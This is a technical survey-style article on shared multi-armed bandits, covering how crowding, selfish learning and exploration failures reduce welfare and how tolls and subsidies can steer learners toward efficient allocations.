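# Using payments to steer self-interested learners toward efficient use of shared bandit resources

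## What is a shared bandit, and why might its players need payments?

In a shared bandit, several players repeatedly choose among the same resources without knowing at the start how good each one is, and a player may get less from a resource when others choose it too. Economists and computer scientists use shared bandits to study radio devices that compete for channels, drivers who compete for roads, and other cases of crowding under uncertainty. Because each player acts in its own interest, a designer who cares about the players' total reward, such as a spectrum regulator or a road authority, may want them to choose differently. The designer can try to change their choices with tolls, which charge players for choosing a resource, or subsidies, which pay them for choosing it.

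### One player, many arms

The single-player bandit problem is named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines that look alike but pay differently, and each machine is called an arm. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the basic model, which has K arms and T rounds. Each arm has its own reward distribution, which is fixed and unknown to the player. In each round, the player picks one arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1, a fresh draw from that arm's distribution. The player sees only this reward, not what the other arms would have given.

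This last condition creates the difficulty. A player who always picks the arm that looks best (exploitation) never finds out whether another arm is better, and a player who keeps trying other arms (exploration) gives up reward while doing so. The standard measure of how well a player handles the trade-off is regret. If m is the mean of the best arm and μ(a) the mean of arm a, then regret after T rounds is

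R(T) = mT − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)],

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the arms actually picked. A player stuck on an inferior arm loses the same amount every round, so its regret grows in proportion to T. A sensible rule does better. Suppose the player tries each arm N times and then commits to the one with the higher average. The trials cost at most N per arm, and the arm it commits to falls short of the best by at most about √(log T / N) per round. Balancing the two losses gives N of roughly T^(2/3), and total regret of the same order. Rules that drop an arm as soon as the evidence against it is strong enough bring regret down to about √(KT log T), as Slivkins shows. In both cases the average loss per round goes to zero.

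### Several players, and what happens when they meet

The first reason to put more than one player into this model came from radio engineering. Much licensed spectrum is unused most of the time, and a device that can sense or learn which channels are free could use it. Boursier and Perchet (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits*, describe a trial in Rennes in which a single device learned to choose among three channels. After 129 transmissions, its success rate was twice that of devices that chose at random. When many such devices share the channels, they all favor the same ones and interfere with each other.

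How much players lose by sharing an arm depends on the crowding rule. In *Performance and Convergence of Multi-user Online Learning*, Tekin and Liu (2011) treat channels as arms and model a user's reward as the channel's rate times a factor that depends on how many users are on it. They list three simple cases from earlier work. Under fair sharing, n users on a channel each get 1/n of its rate. Under random access, one randomly chosen user gets the full rate and the others get nothing. Under the collision rule, users who share a channel all get nothing.

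Fair sharing and random access give a player the same expected reward, so a player who thinks only of the current round treats them alike, but they differ in what players learn. In the splitting model from *Competing for Shareable Arms in Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), every player on an arm sees the arm's total reward. In the random-winner model from *Competitive Multi-armed Bandit Games for Resource Sharing* (Li and Duan, 2025), the losers see how many others chose the arm but learn nothing about the arm itself. If five players choose the same arm, all five learn about it under the first rule, but only the winner does under the second. Players can learn even less under the collision rule, because a device that sees only its own reward cannot tell a collision from a bad channel.

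Roads fit the same description, but crowding has a more gradual effect and there are far more players. *Learning an Unknown Network State in Routing Games* (Wu and Amin, 2019) models the travel time on each stretch of road as rising with traffic and also depending on an unknown condition, such as damage to a bridge. Travel times depend on the drivers' combined choices, though no single driver is big enough to change the traffic.

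### Two players and two arms

Nearly everything that goes wrong in a shared bandit shows up in a very small case. Arm A has mean 0.9 and arm B has mean 0.3. There are two players, and players on the same arm split its reward equally. Suppose first that both players know the means. Their expected rewards in one round, first player first, are:

| | Second player on A | Second player on B |
|---|---|---|
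| First player on A | 0.45, 0.45 (total 0.90) | 0.90, 0.30 (total 1.20) |
| First player on B | 0.30, 0.90 (total 1.20) | 0.15, 0.15 (total 0.30) |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Here the only one is for both players to choose A, because A gives a player more whatever the other does. If the other player is on A, choosing A gives 0.45 and choosing B gives 0.30. If the other is on B, A gives 0.90 and B gives 0.15.

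Social welfare is the sum of the players' rewards. It excludes payments because they only transfer money. In the example, welfare is 0.9 in equilibrium and 1.2 when the players separate. *Worst-case equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) proposed the price of anarchy, which compares the worst equilibrium with the optimum, as a measure of how well a system of self-interested users performs. For rewards, it is convenient to divide the optimal welfare by the worst equilibrium welfare, so that 1 means no loss and larger numbers mean greater loss. The price of anarchy in the example is 1.2/0.9, or 4/3. For two players under the splitting rule, it can be close to 1.5 if B's mean is just under half of A's.

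Xu and colleagues give a simple way to find the equilibrium for any number of arms and players, provided no two arms tie. For a reward level z, an arm with mean μ has room for ⌊μ/z⌋ players (μ/z rounded down) who each get at least z. The equilibrium uses the highest z at which the arms together have room for all the players. In the two-arm example, that level is 0.45, with two places on A and none on B. In their illustration, three players face arms worth 1, 0.4 and 0.2. At equilibrium, two players share the first arm and one takes the second, for a total of 1.4, although moving one player from the first arm to the third would raise the total to 1.6.

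The loss comes from a congestion externality, which is the reward a player takes from others by joining their arm. When the second player joins the first on A, it gains 0.45 and the first player's reward falls by the same amount, from 0.90 to 0.45. This holds generally under equal splitting. A player who joins n others on an arm of mean μ gets μ/(n+1), and the others together lose μ/(n+1), because the arm's total mean reward is μ however many players share it. On B, the second player would have added 0.30 to the total reward. It chooses A anyway because it considers only its own reward, which is 0.45 on A and 0.30 on B.

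Suppose instead that players who collide receive nothing, with the means still at 0.9 and 0.3. A player who expects the other to choose A now prefers B, so there are two equilibria in which the players choose different arms, each with total welfare of 1.2. This largely removes the conflict between private and social interest, but the players must still settle who gets A. If neither gives way and both randomise, each chooses A with probability 3/4 in equilibrium, since the expected reward is then 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.225 from A and 0.3 × 3/4 = 0.225 from B. Total welfare is 0.45, lower than under the splitting rule.

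Under the collision rule, if there are at least as many arms as players and each arm has the same mean reward for every player, the optimum simply assigns one player to each of the best arms. The problem is harder when players are active only part of the time. *Approximating Optimal Policies in Heterogeneous Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (Arroues-Paykin, Boursier and Perchet, 2026) considers devices that are each awake with their own probability. Several devices can then usefully share a channel, and the paper proves that finding the best allocation is NP-hard, even for a designer who knows every mean and probability.

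### Could the players manage without money?

Under the splitting rule, a player who moves from A to B loses 0.15, and the other player gains 0.45. Because the gain is larger than the loss, both players could benefit by taking turns on A. Each would then average 0.60 a round instead of 0.45.

Turn-taking lasts only if players don't gain by skipping their turns on B. Suppose the players agree that after any breach both will stay on A forever, and that each values a reward one round later at a fraction δ of its present value. A player due on B can take the turn and receive 0.30 now, 0.90 next round, and so on, alternating, or skip it and receive 0.45 in every round. Taking the turn is worth more when δ is above 1/3, so even fairly impatient players can keep the agreement. Boursier and Perchet describe bandit algorithms that rely on threats of this kind to keep selfish players to a common plan.

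This bargain works only under demanding conditions, though. The same players must meet repeatedly without knowing which round is the last. If they knew, both would choose A in that round, then in the round before it, and so on back to the start. They must also notice a breach and agree on whose turn it is. Two radios following the same protocol might meet these conditions, but thousands of drivers who do not know one another will not, and payments can help most in cases like theirs.

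### When nobody knows what B is worth

Suppose now that the players know A's mean is 0.9 but believe B's is 0.9 with probability 1/4 and 0.1 with probability 3/4. B's expected mean is still 0.3. Players who maximise this round's reward expect 0.45 each from sharing A and 0.30 from trying B alone, so both choose A. They then observe nothing about B, so their beliefs stay the same and they repeat the choice in every round. If B's mean is in fact 0.9, they collect an average of 0.9 between them per round when they could have collected 1.8.

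Wu and Amin prove that the same thing can happen on roads even when a public information system pools every driver's experience. In their model, traffic and beliefs converge with probability 1. Drivers end up with correct estimates of travel times on the roads they use, but they may remain wrong forever about roads that nobody uses.

Suppose one visit to B reveals which kind of arm it is, and the other player stays on A. The trial lowers the trier's expected reward by 0.15 in that round. With probability 1/4, the trier finds a good arm and stays there, earning 0.90 instead of 0.45 from then on, an expected gain of 0.1125 in each later round. The other player gains the same 0.1125, because it then has A to itself. This second gain is an information externality, the value to others of what one player's trial reveals. (In this example, the other player benefits even if nobody tells it the result.)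 The trier ignores this gain, as well as the 0.45 that the other player gains during the trial from having A alone.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of how people learn from one another's choices, distinguishes these two effects because either can occur without the other. Two diners who never compete for a table may still each wait for the other to test a new restaurant, and two drivers who know every road perfectly may still crowd the same one. In the example above, both effects lead to too little use of B, but they do not always push in the same direction. If many players keep what they learn to themselves, each may repeat trials that others have already made, and the group then explores too much. Li and Duan find that pooling observations among N players can cut the time needed to learn the arms by roughly a factor of N.

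### Three kinds of player

Whether a payment works depends on how players respond to it, and results in this field rest on one of three assumptions about that.

Myopic players maximise the current round's reward given what they believe. This assumption suits customers who buy once and drivers who don't think about next month's commute, but learning fails most easily under it. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, recall a classic case without crowding, in which rewards are either 0 or 1 and players start with one observation of each arm. If the better arm gave 0 and the worse arm gave 1, the worse arm's average always stays above zero, so nobody returns to the better one. With means of 0.9 and 0.3, this happens with probability 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, prove that such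 failures still occur with substantial probability when players start with many observations and are moderately optimistic about arms they have seldom tried. The 2026 paper adds that the group can still fail when each player makes several decisions in a row and so has some reason to explore for its own benefit.

Far-sighted Bayesian players start from a belief, update it by Bayes' rule, and weigh later rounds as well as the current one. In the example, a player that discounts the future by a factor β per round and expects the other to stay on A will try B when 0.1125 × β/(1−β) exceeds 0.15, which happens when β is above 4/7. But each player would rather the other tried B first, because in that round the player on A collects 0.90 while the player trying B expects 0.30. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, treat information from trials as a public good and find this free-riding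 in equilibrium. They also find that a player may experiment more now because good news will lead others to experiment sooner. Competition for a shared arm adds another motive. In a model by Thomas (2021), in *Strategic Experimentation with Congestion*, two players each have their own risky arm and share a safe arm that only one can use at a time. The safe arm becomes more attractive because occupying it has a strategic value.

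Patience solves part of this problem. At any fixed discount factor, even an optimal player may settle on an inferior arm, but Fudenberg and He (2026) prove in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* that, for a broad class of initial beliefs, the average loss from imperfect learning vanishes as players become patient. In their model, travellers who are both patient and long-lived approach a Wardrop equilibrium, the standard equilibrium concept for road traffic, in which every route in use is as quick as any alternative. Fully informed selfish drivers would reach the same equilibrium. It may still be badly congested, so patience does not solve the problem of crowding.

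The weakest assumption about the players is that each one's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever their beliefs or foresight. With several players, regret is measured against the best fixed arm in hindsight, given what the others actually did. Many learning rules meet this standard, including Exp3, which picks arms at random with weights that grow with past rewards. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, points out that bounds on welfare at equilibrium mean little if the players never reach one, and shows that some of those bounds also hold for players who merely keep regret low.

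Players who each achieve low regret can still do poorly as a group. In the two-arm example with means 0.9 and 0.3, a player earns at least 0.15 less per round on B than on A, whatever the other player does. A player whose regret is at most 100 after 10,000 rounds can therefore have chosen B at most 666 times. If both players learn this well, they are together on A in more than 8,600 rounds. This holds even if they do not know the means at the start, because they crowd A once they learn it is better. Taking turns would give each of them more, but each would have high regret, since always choosing A against an opponent who alternates earns 0.675 a round and taking turns earns 0.60.

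### What a payment scheme has to achieve

Four requirements recur in the design of payments. The first is efficiency. Once payments are in place, the players' own choices should maximise social welfare, which means a price of anarchy of 1. The second is incentive compatibility, which matters when the designer has to ask players what they have seen. It requires that honest reporting be each player's best choice, given what the scheme assumes about the others. In the example, if only one player knows that A is good, that player gains by calling A poor. A designer who believes the report will send the other player elsewhere, and the first player will get 0.90 instead of 0.45.

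A scheme is individually rational if it leaves no player worse off than staying out. Whether a scheme meets this condition depends on what "staying out" means. If a toll on A drives one player to B, that player gets 0.30, which is better than using no arm but worse than the 0.45 it had before the toll. A subsidy on B would compensate that player, but someone would have to fund it. Budget balance limits what the designer can pay out. In the weak form, the scheme never pays out more than it collects, and in the strict form, it pays out exactly what it collects.

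When the designer knows the means, the two-player example allows all of this at once. If a player alone on A pays 0.30 to the player on B, both end up with 0.60. The player on B would get only 0.45 by joining A, and the player on A would get only 0.15 by joining B, so neither gains by switching. Both are better off than without the scheme, the designer neither pays nor collects anything, and nobody has to report anything. But choosing 0.30 required knowing B's mean. If that mean is really 0.10, the player on B ends up with 0.40 and returns to A for 0.45, so welfare is lost again.

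## How much welfare is lost when each player learns for itself?

In the two-player example, selfish players lose a quarter of the attainable welfare when they know the arms, and half of it when they wrongly ignore a good one. For larger groups, Li and Duan prove that the ratio of optimal to selfish welfare can grow without limit as more players join. Xu and colleagues prove that the ratio stays below 2 in a game with the same expected rewards, provided there are no ties. These results are compatible because Xu and colleagues consider players who know the arms, while Li and Duan allow for players who never find out what the other arms are worth.

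### Far-sighted players who learn alone

Li and Duan's model has N players and K arms, with K larger than N, so every player could have its own arm. In each round, arm k yields 1 with probability μ_k and 0 otherwise. Nobody knows these probabilities, and any two of them differ by more than a small gap η. When several players choose the same arm, the random-winner rule applies, and only the winner learns about the arm. Players do not communicate, so they cannot free-ride on each other's trials.

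Each player starts with its own guess about each arm's mean, written θ_k for arm k. The player's first observation of an arm replaces the guess entirely, and from then on its estimate is the average of its observations of that arm. If it never observes the arm, it keeps the guess. The discount factor ρ sets how far-sighted players are.

A player must also forecast how crowded each arm will be. Li and Duan assume that each player believes the others share its estimates and works out the resulting equilibrium. They defend this by proving that a player's estimate next round will, on average, equal its current one. But this does not imply that other players, who have seen different draws, hold the same estimate, so the forecast is best treated as an assumption about behaviour.

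### When a player switches arms

Suppose a player is on arm k, where it expects a reward of r_k this round after allowing for crowding. A myopic player moves to arm j if the expected reward there, r_j, is higher than r_k. A far-sighted player also cares about what it would learn. If it has observed j less often than k, it accepts a somewhat lower reward in order to try j. Li and Duan show that the most it will give up is

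Δ = (c_k − c_j)(1 − r_k) / [(n_j + 1) c_j (c_k + 1)],

where c_k and c_j count its past observations of the two arms and n_j is the number of players it expects to find on j. The switching threshold lies between r_k − Δ and r_k, and it falls as ρ rises. If the player has observed j more often than k, Δ is negative and the player demands a premium to move.

For example, suppose a player shares arm k with one other player and estimates the arm's mean at 0.8, so r_k is 0.4. It has observed arm k 20 times and arm j 4 times, and it expects to be alone on j. Then Δ is 16 × 0.6 / (4 × 21), or about 0.11. If the estimated mean of j is 0.36, a myopic player stays on k, but a sufficiently patient one moves. If the player expects to share j with another player, its expected reward there halves to 0.18 and Δ also halves, so it stays on k however patient it is. With ten times as many observations of both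 arms, Δ falls to about 0.01. Experienced players therefore behave almost myopically, and their choices settle into an equilibrium of the one-round game.

Li and Duan compare these players with a designer who sees every observation and assigns the arms to maximise the total discounted reward. The designer never puts two players on one arm, because moving one of them to any free arm raises the total. The designer uses a threshold only to choose which N arms to use. This threshold has the same form as the selfish one, but with pooled observation counts and no crowding terms. In the example, the designer would send one of the two players to j even if j's estimated mean were only 0.05.

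### How long learning takes

To rank the arms correctly, a player needs each estimate to be within η/2 of the true mean. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its mean, implies that after (2/η²) ln(2KN/δ) observations of every arm, a given player has the ranking wrong with probability at most δ/N. The chance that any of the N players has it wrong is therefore at most δ. If players choose all arms equally often, each observes a particular arm in at most one round out of K. Li and Duan conclude that selfish learning takes time of order (K/η²) ln(KN/δ).

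The designer needs only one correct ranking, and it collects N observations per round because its players are on N different arms. Its learning time is therefore of order (K/(Nη²)) ln(K/δ). The factor N comes from pooling observations, so that each trial informs every player's assignment. The smaller logarithm reduces the time a little further, because the designer does not have to guard against N separate errors.

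With 10 arms, 5 players, a gap of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, these formulas (with their constants) give about 15,200 rounds for selfish players and 2,400 for the designer. Collisions widen the difference, because players who choose arms at random each win the arm they pick only about 82% of the time. This raises the selfish players' total to about 18,600 rounds.

The factor N is convincing for players who explore evenly, but the argument doesn't establish a lower bound for selfish learning. Hoeffding's inequality shows that this many observations are enough, while a lower bound requires showing that fewer are not. Players who pursue their own reward also have no reason to choose all arms equally often. Some may never try certain arms, and Li and Duan's result on the price of anarchy relies on such players.

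### Why the loss can grow with the number of players

Li and Duan define the price of anarchy as the largest possible ratio of the designer's total discounted reward to the selfish players' total, with both counted from the first round. The ratio therefore includes losses during learning as well as at equilibrium.

Suppose every player initially believes that arm 1 is more than N times as good as any other arm, and ρ is close to zero. Even if all N players crowd onto arm 1, each expects θ₁/N, which is more than it expects from having another arm to itself. So they all choose arm 1. If μ₁ is close to 1, the winner almost always sees a success, nobody's opinion of arm 1 falls, and nobody tries anything else. The group earns μ₁ per round, however many players it has. If arm 1 really is the best and the designer uses the N best arms from the start, the ratio is

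(μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_N) / μ₁ = 1 + (μ₂ + … + μ_N) / μ₁.

Each of the N − 1 means in the last sum is smaller than μ₁, so the ratio is always below N. It approaches N when the N best arms are almost equally good. The ratio can therefore grow without bound only if the number of players does, although Li and Duan call the price of anarchy infinite. The earlier example in which neither player tries B is a two-player case of the same failure, with a ratio of 2.

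The proof that nothing worse can happen relies on the claim that selfish players do worst when they all stay on one arm, with their reward taken to be μ₁ per round. This value is correct only if they crowd the best arm. Initial guesses can be wrong in the model, so players can also crowd a bad arm.

Two players choose among three arms with means 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01, but both believe that the third arm is worth 0.9 and the others 0.1 each. Each player expects 0.45 from sharing the third arm and 0.1 from having another arm to itself, so both choose the third and earn a combined 0.01 on average. The two best arms would have given them 1.7, which is 170 times as much. The formula's upper bound on this ratio is only 1.89 for these arms. As ρ approaches zero, only the first round counts, so the price of anarchy is at least 170 with two players, and making the third arm worse raises it further.

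The loss is large even if the designer also has to learn, rather than starting on the best arms as the proof assumes. A designer with the same wrong beliefs as the players would still separate them, putting one on the third arm and one elsewhere, and would earn at least 0.81, or 81 times the selfish total. The formula is therefore the worst case only among situations in which players crowd the best arm, not an upper limit for the model as a whole.

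Patient players lose little in this counterexample. The player who wins the third arm will almost certainly see a failure and leave, and the other will do the same a round later. Players who crowd a bad arm discover their mistake, but those who underrate an arm and never visit it get no evidence against their belief. Li and Duan's original case, in which players ignore good arms, is therefore more serious in a long game.

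### The loss that remains when players know the arms

The equal-sharing game that Xu and colleagues study gives players the same expected rewards as Li and Duan's game, so the two have the same equilibria once the players know the means. The price of anarchy at equilibrium is at most

(N + min{K, N} − 1) / N,

which equals 2 − 1/N when there are at least as many arms as players. It reaches 1.9 for ten players.

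The proof starts from the fact that, at equilibrium, no player wants to move to an empty arm. The mean of every empty arm is therefore below what each player already gets, and so below the average reward per player, W/N, where W is total welfare at equilibrium. The optimum uses the min{K, N} best arms. The equilibrium uses at least one of these arms and no others, so the optimum adds at most min{K, N} − 1 arms, each worth less than W/N. Adding their means to W gives the bound. Welfare can come arbitrarily close to the bound when one arm is worth 1 and the others just under 1/N. All players then choose the first arm for a total of 1, although separate arms would give almost 2 − 1/N.

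With ten players, crowding alone can reduce welfare by a factor of at most 1.9, while the ignorance in Li and Duan's example can reduce it by a factor of almost 10. If the players knew that the ten best arms were all worth nearly 1, each would take a different arm and no welfare would be lost.

Learning can therefore remove much of the loss, but only until players reach the equilibrium. In an algorithm by Xu and colleagues, for example, each player estimates the means, computes the equilibrium they imply, and lists its places from best paid to worst. In the earlier three-player example with means of 1, 0.4 and 0.2, the list is arm 1, arm 1, arm 2. Players go through the list in turn, each starting at a different point, so that together they fill every place in each round. When a player reaches the worst-paid place, it sometimes instead tries an arm outside the list that might still prove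 better.

If everyone follows the algorithm for T rounds, the expected number of rounds out of equilibrium grows only as log T, and no player can gain more than order log T by deviating. The players in this example learn almost perfectly but still fall 0.2 short of the optimum in almost every round.

Players can take a long time to reach equilibrium. In a simulation with 25 arms and 8 players who did not know how many others there were, play was out of equilibrium in 14% of the first 500,000 rounds. A bound on equilibrium welfare does not cover those rounds. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) proposes a separate measure, the price of learning, which compares the expected social cost at a given moment during learning with the lowest possible cost.

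Players may also settle on a worse equilibrium. In the one above, they take different places according to an agreed order. Without such an order, players who all randomise in the same way sometimes crowd one arm and leave another empty. For three players and arms worth 1, 0.6 and 0.48, Xu and colleagues calculate total welfare of about 1.38 in this symmetric equilibrium, compared with 1.60 in the equilibrium where players do not randomise and an optimum of 2.08. Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis (2026) prove in *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* that independent learning can lead to a symmetric equilibrium when players observe the cost and number of users of each resource they choose.

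### Players who are active only part of the time

Under the collision rule, an extra player on an arm can destroy reward instead of only taking it from others. Collisions give players who are always active a reason to spread out across arms, but players who are active only some of the time have less reason to move, because the arm may be free when they need it.

Arroues-Paykin and colleagues show how large the loss can be. In their example, N players are each active half the time, and there are two arms, one worth 1 and the other 4^(−N). A player who shares the first arm with everyone else succeeds when the other N − 1 are all inactive. This happens with probability 2^(−(N−1)), which is still more than the second arm offers. The only equilibrium in which no player randomizes has all of them on the first arm, where total welfare is N × 2^(−N). Reserving the first arm for a single player would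 give at least 1/2, so the ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare is at least 2^(N−1)/N. This bound is 3.2 for five players and about 51 for ten. The players know the means and one another's activity rates, so the loss does not come from ignorance, and they have no better equilibrium to coordinate on.

The example relies on one arm being vastly better than the other. When arm means are similar, Arroues-Paykin and colleagues prove a much milder bound. They measure a player's load as p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that it is active. Let q be the largest such probability and x the average load per arm. If x is at most 1/(1 − q), the price of anarchy is at most

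(highest mean / lowest mean) × e^(qx) / (1 − q).

The bound is 1.46 when means are between 0.8 and 1, players are active at most 10% of the time, and the average load is 0.5. It falls to 1.27 if players are active at most 1% of the time, and almost all of that comes from the spread in means. Letting devices choose their own channels may therefore lose little welfare in a network where many devices each transmit rarely and the channels are of similar quality.

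### What it takes to reach the optimum without payments

Tekin and Liu study how much players must know and cooperate to reach the optimum by learning. They assume that players follow a fixed learning rule even when another choice would give them a higher reward, and they compare three cases.

In the first case, players don't know the arms or how many other players there are, and they cannot communicate. Each runs Exp3. When the learning rate is very small, a player becomes more likely to choose an arm if it pays more than the player's current average, and less likely if it pays less. For almost all arm means and crowding rules, play then converges to equilibria in which each player always chooses the same arm. Some of these equilibria may be better than others, and the optimum may not be among them, as in the two-arm example.

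In the second case, players know the size of the group and can find out how many others are on their arm. Each player estimates the reward from every arm for every possible number of users, then calculates which allocation would maximise the total. It draws an arm from those used in that allocation and stays if the number of players there matches the allocation. Otherwise it draws again. Average welfare converges to the optimum, but with M players the regret after n rounds is of order n^((2M−1)/(2M) + ε), where ε is an arbitrarily small positive number.

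The bound on total welfare loss over n rounds grows as n^0.75 for two players and n^0.95 for ten. Ignoring constants, cutting the bound on average loss per round by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as many rounds for two players and 10^20 times as many for ten. The bound is weaker for larger groups because the proof relies on rounds in which all the players explore at once to produce every combination of arm and crowd size. To keep such rounds frequent enough, each player's exploration rate must fall very slowly when the group is large.

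In the third case, each arm's quality is unknown but constant rather than random. If players know the size of the group and that crowding lowers rewards, they can reach the optimum in finite time without communicating.

Better information helps the players find the optimum, but they stay there because they follow the rule. In the two-arm example, the second rule would leave one player on the worse arm. A fully informed selfish player would switch arms, so without repeated-game threats, a designer needs a payment to keep that player in place.

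### What makes the loss large

When N players know the values of at least N arms and players on the same arm share its reward equally, the equilibrium is optimal if the N-th best arm is worth more than half the best one, because nobody gains by joining an occupied arm. Players who misjudge the arms may neglect good ones, and the better those arms are, the more welfare is lost. The table gives the ratio of optimal to selfish welfare for ten myopic players and eleven arms.

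| True means | Players know the means | Players believe every other arm is worth less than a tenth of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best arms all worth almost 1 | About 1 | Almost 10 |
| One arm worth almost 1, the rest just under 0.1 | Almost 1.9 | Almost 1.9 |

The effect of adding players depends on the crowding rule. With three arms and equal sharing, the bound from Xu and colleagues falls from 1.67 for three players to 1.2 for ten and 1.07 for thirty. As more players choose the best arm, each one's share shrinks until even a poor arm attracts someone, and welfare is highest once every arm is in use.

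Under the collision rule, adding players eventually lowers total welfare. If there are many players and each is rarely active, the chance that exactly one is active on an arm with load x is about x × e^(−x). This chance peaks at 0.37 when x is 1 and falls to 0.03 when x is 5. At a load of 5, selfish players get only about one eleventh of the best possible welfare, even if all the arms are identical, because each player still gains a little by taking part.

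Patience matters most when players hold wrong beliefs about arms they have not tried. Suppose ten players share an arm worth almost 1, so each gets 0.10 per round. One of them thinks another arm is worth 1 with probability 5% and nothing otherwise, and a single trial would reveal its value. If the others stay on the shared arm, the player gives up 0.05 in expected reward now for an expected gain of 0.045 in every later round, so it tries the new arm if its discount factor is above 0.53. If it gives the arm only a 1% chance, its discount factor must be above 0.91. Li and Duan's simulations with ten players are consistent with this, with a ratio above 10 at a discount factor of 0.05 and about 2 at 0.95, although the arm means also differ between the two runs. A myopic player with the 5% belief would need a one-off subsidy of just over 0.05 to try the arm. If the arm turned out to be worth 1,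 the group's total reward would roughly double from then on.

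## When does a toll equal to the crowding cost make learners efficient?

A Pigouvian, or marginal-cost, toll charges each player for its congestion externality, which is the reward other players lose because of its choice. The player's net reward is then what its choice adds to the total, so it gains from switching arms only if the switch raises the total. With only a few players, the externality depends heavily on who else is on the arm, and the designer must choose between a fixed toll and one that varies with crowding.

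### Two players and two arms

In the earlier example with equal splitting, arms A and B have means 0.9 and 0.3. Suppose the designer charges t for each visit to A. If the other player is on A, joining it yields 0.45 − t and choosing B yields 0.30, so a player prefers B when t is above 0.15. If the other player is on B, choosing A yields 0.90 − t and joining B yields 0.15, so a player prefers A when t is below 0.75. With any fixed toll strictly between 0.15 and 0.75, the only equilibria in which neither player randomises are therefore the efficient ones, with one player on each arm. A toll of 0.45 is the safest choice if the designer is unsure of the means, because either player would then lose 0.30 by switching arms from the efficient split.

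The toll of 0.45 equals the harm that a second player would do by joining A. A fixed Pigouvian toll is usually set to the harm that players do at the efficient allocation. Here that toll would be zero, because the players take nothing from each other once they separate, and both would return to A.

The designer could also charge players for the harm they are currently causing. A player alone on an arm pays nothing, two players on A pay 0.45 each, and two players on B pay 0.15 each. The table compares net rewards under the two tolls.

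| | Fixed toll of 0.45 on A | Toll equal to current harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both on A | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| One on A, one on B | 0.45 and 0.30 | 0.90 and 0.30 |
| Both on B | 0.15 and 0.15 | 0 and 0 |
| Collected when the players separate | 0.45 per round | 0 |

Under equal splitting, the harm a player causes equals its own share of the reward. The designer can therefore apply the second toll without knowing either mean, by taking back all the reward from any arm that players share.

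This toll gives players the same net rewards as the collision rule, so if neither leaves A to the other and both randomise, each again chooses A with probability 3/4. Because tolls are only transfers, welfare is then 0.975, compared with 0.90 without a toll. With a fixed toll t, the probability is (0.75 − t)/0.6. The best fixed toll for such players is 0.30, which also gives welfare of 0.975. The fixed toll that best protects the split, 0.45, gives a probability of 1/2 and welfare of 0.90, the same as with no toll.

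A toll on A can also solve the exploration problem from the earlier example, in which B's mean is 0.9 with probability 1/4 and 0.1 otherwise. With a toll of 0.40, a myopic player whose rival is on A expects 0.05 from A and 0.30 from B, so it tries B. The same toll keeps the players apart once they know B's mean, because it is between 0.35 and 0.85, as required if the mean is 0.1, and below 0.45, as required if the mean is 0.9.

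### Prices for players who adapt

Designing prices for players who adjust by trial and error, rather than calculate an equilibrium, goes back to Sandholm's *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* (2002). The designer in this model runs a road network and knows how delay on each road rises with traffic, but not how many people want to travel. It cannot assign routes because it cannot tell drivers apart, so a driver told to take a detour could ignore the instruction.

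Sandholm sets a separate toll on each road. If u drivers use a road and each is delayed by c(u), the toll is u·c′(u), the extra delay that one more driver causes all the others. A driver's total cost is then c(u) + u·c′(u), the rate at which the road's total delay, u·c(u), rises with traffic. A driver who switches to a route with a lower total cost therefore reduces total delay. As long as drivers tend to move toward routes that are currently better for them, total delay keeps falling until nobody can gain by moving.

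If the tolled cost of every road rises with traffic, only the efficient pattern has this property. Sandholm proves that traffic converges to it from any starting point, whatever the demand. The result covers every smooth adjustment process in which drivers tend to move toward better routes and keep switching while anyone could still gain. Once traffic settles, the designer can fix the tolls at their current levels, and the efficient pattern remains stable. *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2005) extends variable pricing to other kinds of harm when total payoffs satisfy a concavity condition.

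The toll can respond to traffic gradually. Hankins, Certório and colleagues (2025), in *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First Order Payoff Modifications*, study tolls that build up with traffic and fade over time. In their example, when there is no toll, half the drivers take a route through a shortcut and the average trip costs 8.5, compared with 8 if nobody took it. A slowly adjusting toll reduces the shortcut's share to about 1%, and they prove that traffic converges for a broad class of learning rules.

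Both models assume that drivers respond to the current costs of all routes, including those that nobody uses. Drivers do not have to try a route to find out what it costs, so these results do not cover exploration.

### A few players can get stuck

With few players, a toll equal to the harm a player currently causes others still ensures that every profitable switch raises welfare. But players may reach a point where no one can raise welfare by switching alone and only a joint move would help.

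Suppose three arms are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The first player can use only the arms worth 1 and 0.9, and the second only those worth 1 and 0.1. Without a toll, the second player always chooses the arm worth 1, because even half of it is worth more than 0.1. The first player then prefers 0.9 alone to 0.5 shared, so total welfare is 1.9, the highest possible.

If players pay a toll equal to the harm they currently do, the efficient allocation is still an equilibrium, but so is one in which the first player takes the best arm and the second takes the arm worth 0.1. The second player would get nothing after the toll by joining the best arm, and the first player would lose 0.1 by leaving it. Welfare in this second equilibrium is 1.1. Crowding is useful here because, without the toll, it would drive the first player to an arm that only that player can use.

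Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, measure the worst-case inefficiency of equilibria in networks with finitely many drivers. When delays are affine, meaning a constant plus a multiple of traffic, total delay at equilibrium can be up to 2.5 times the minimum without tolls and up to 3 times the minimum with marginal-cost tolls. Among tolls that depend only on a road's own delay function, the best constant toll lowers the bound to 2.15, and the best toll that varies with traffic lowers it to 2.012. These bounds also hold for coarse correlated equilibria, which describe the long-run average play of players with low regret, so such players can still end up with these worst-case delays.

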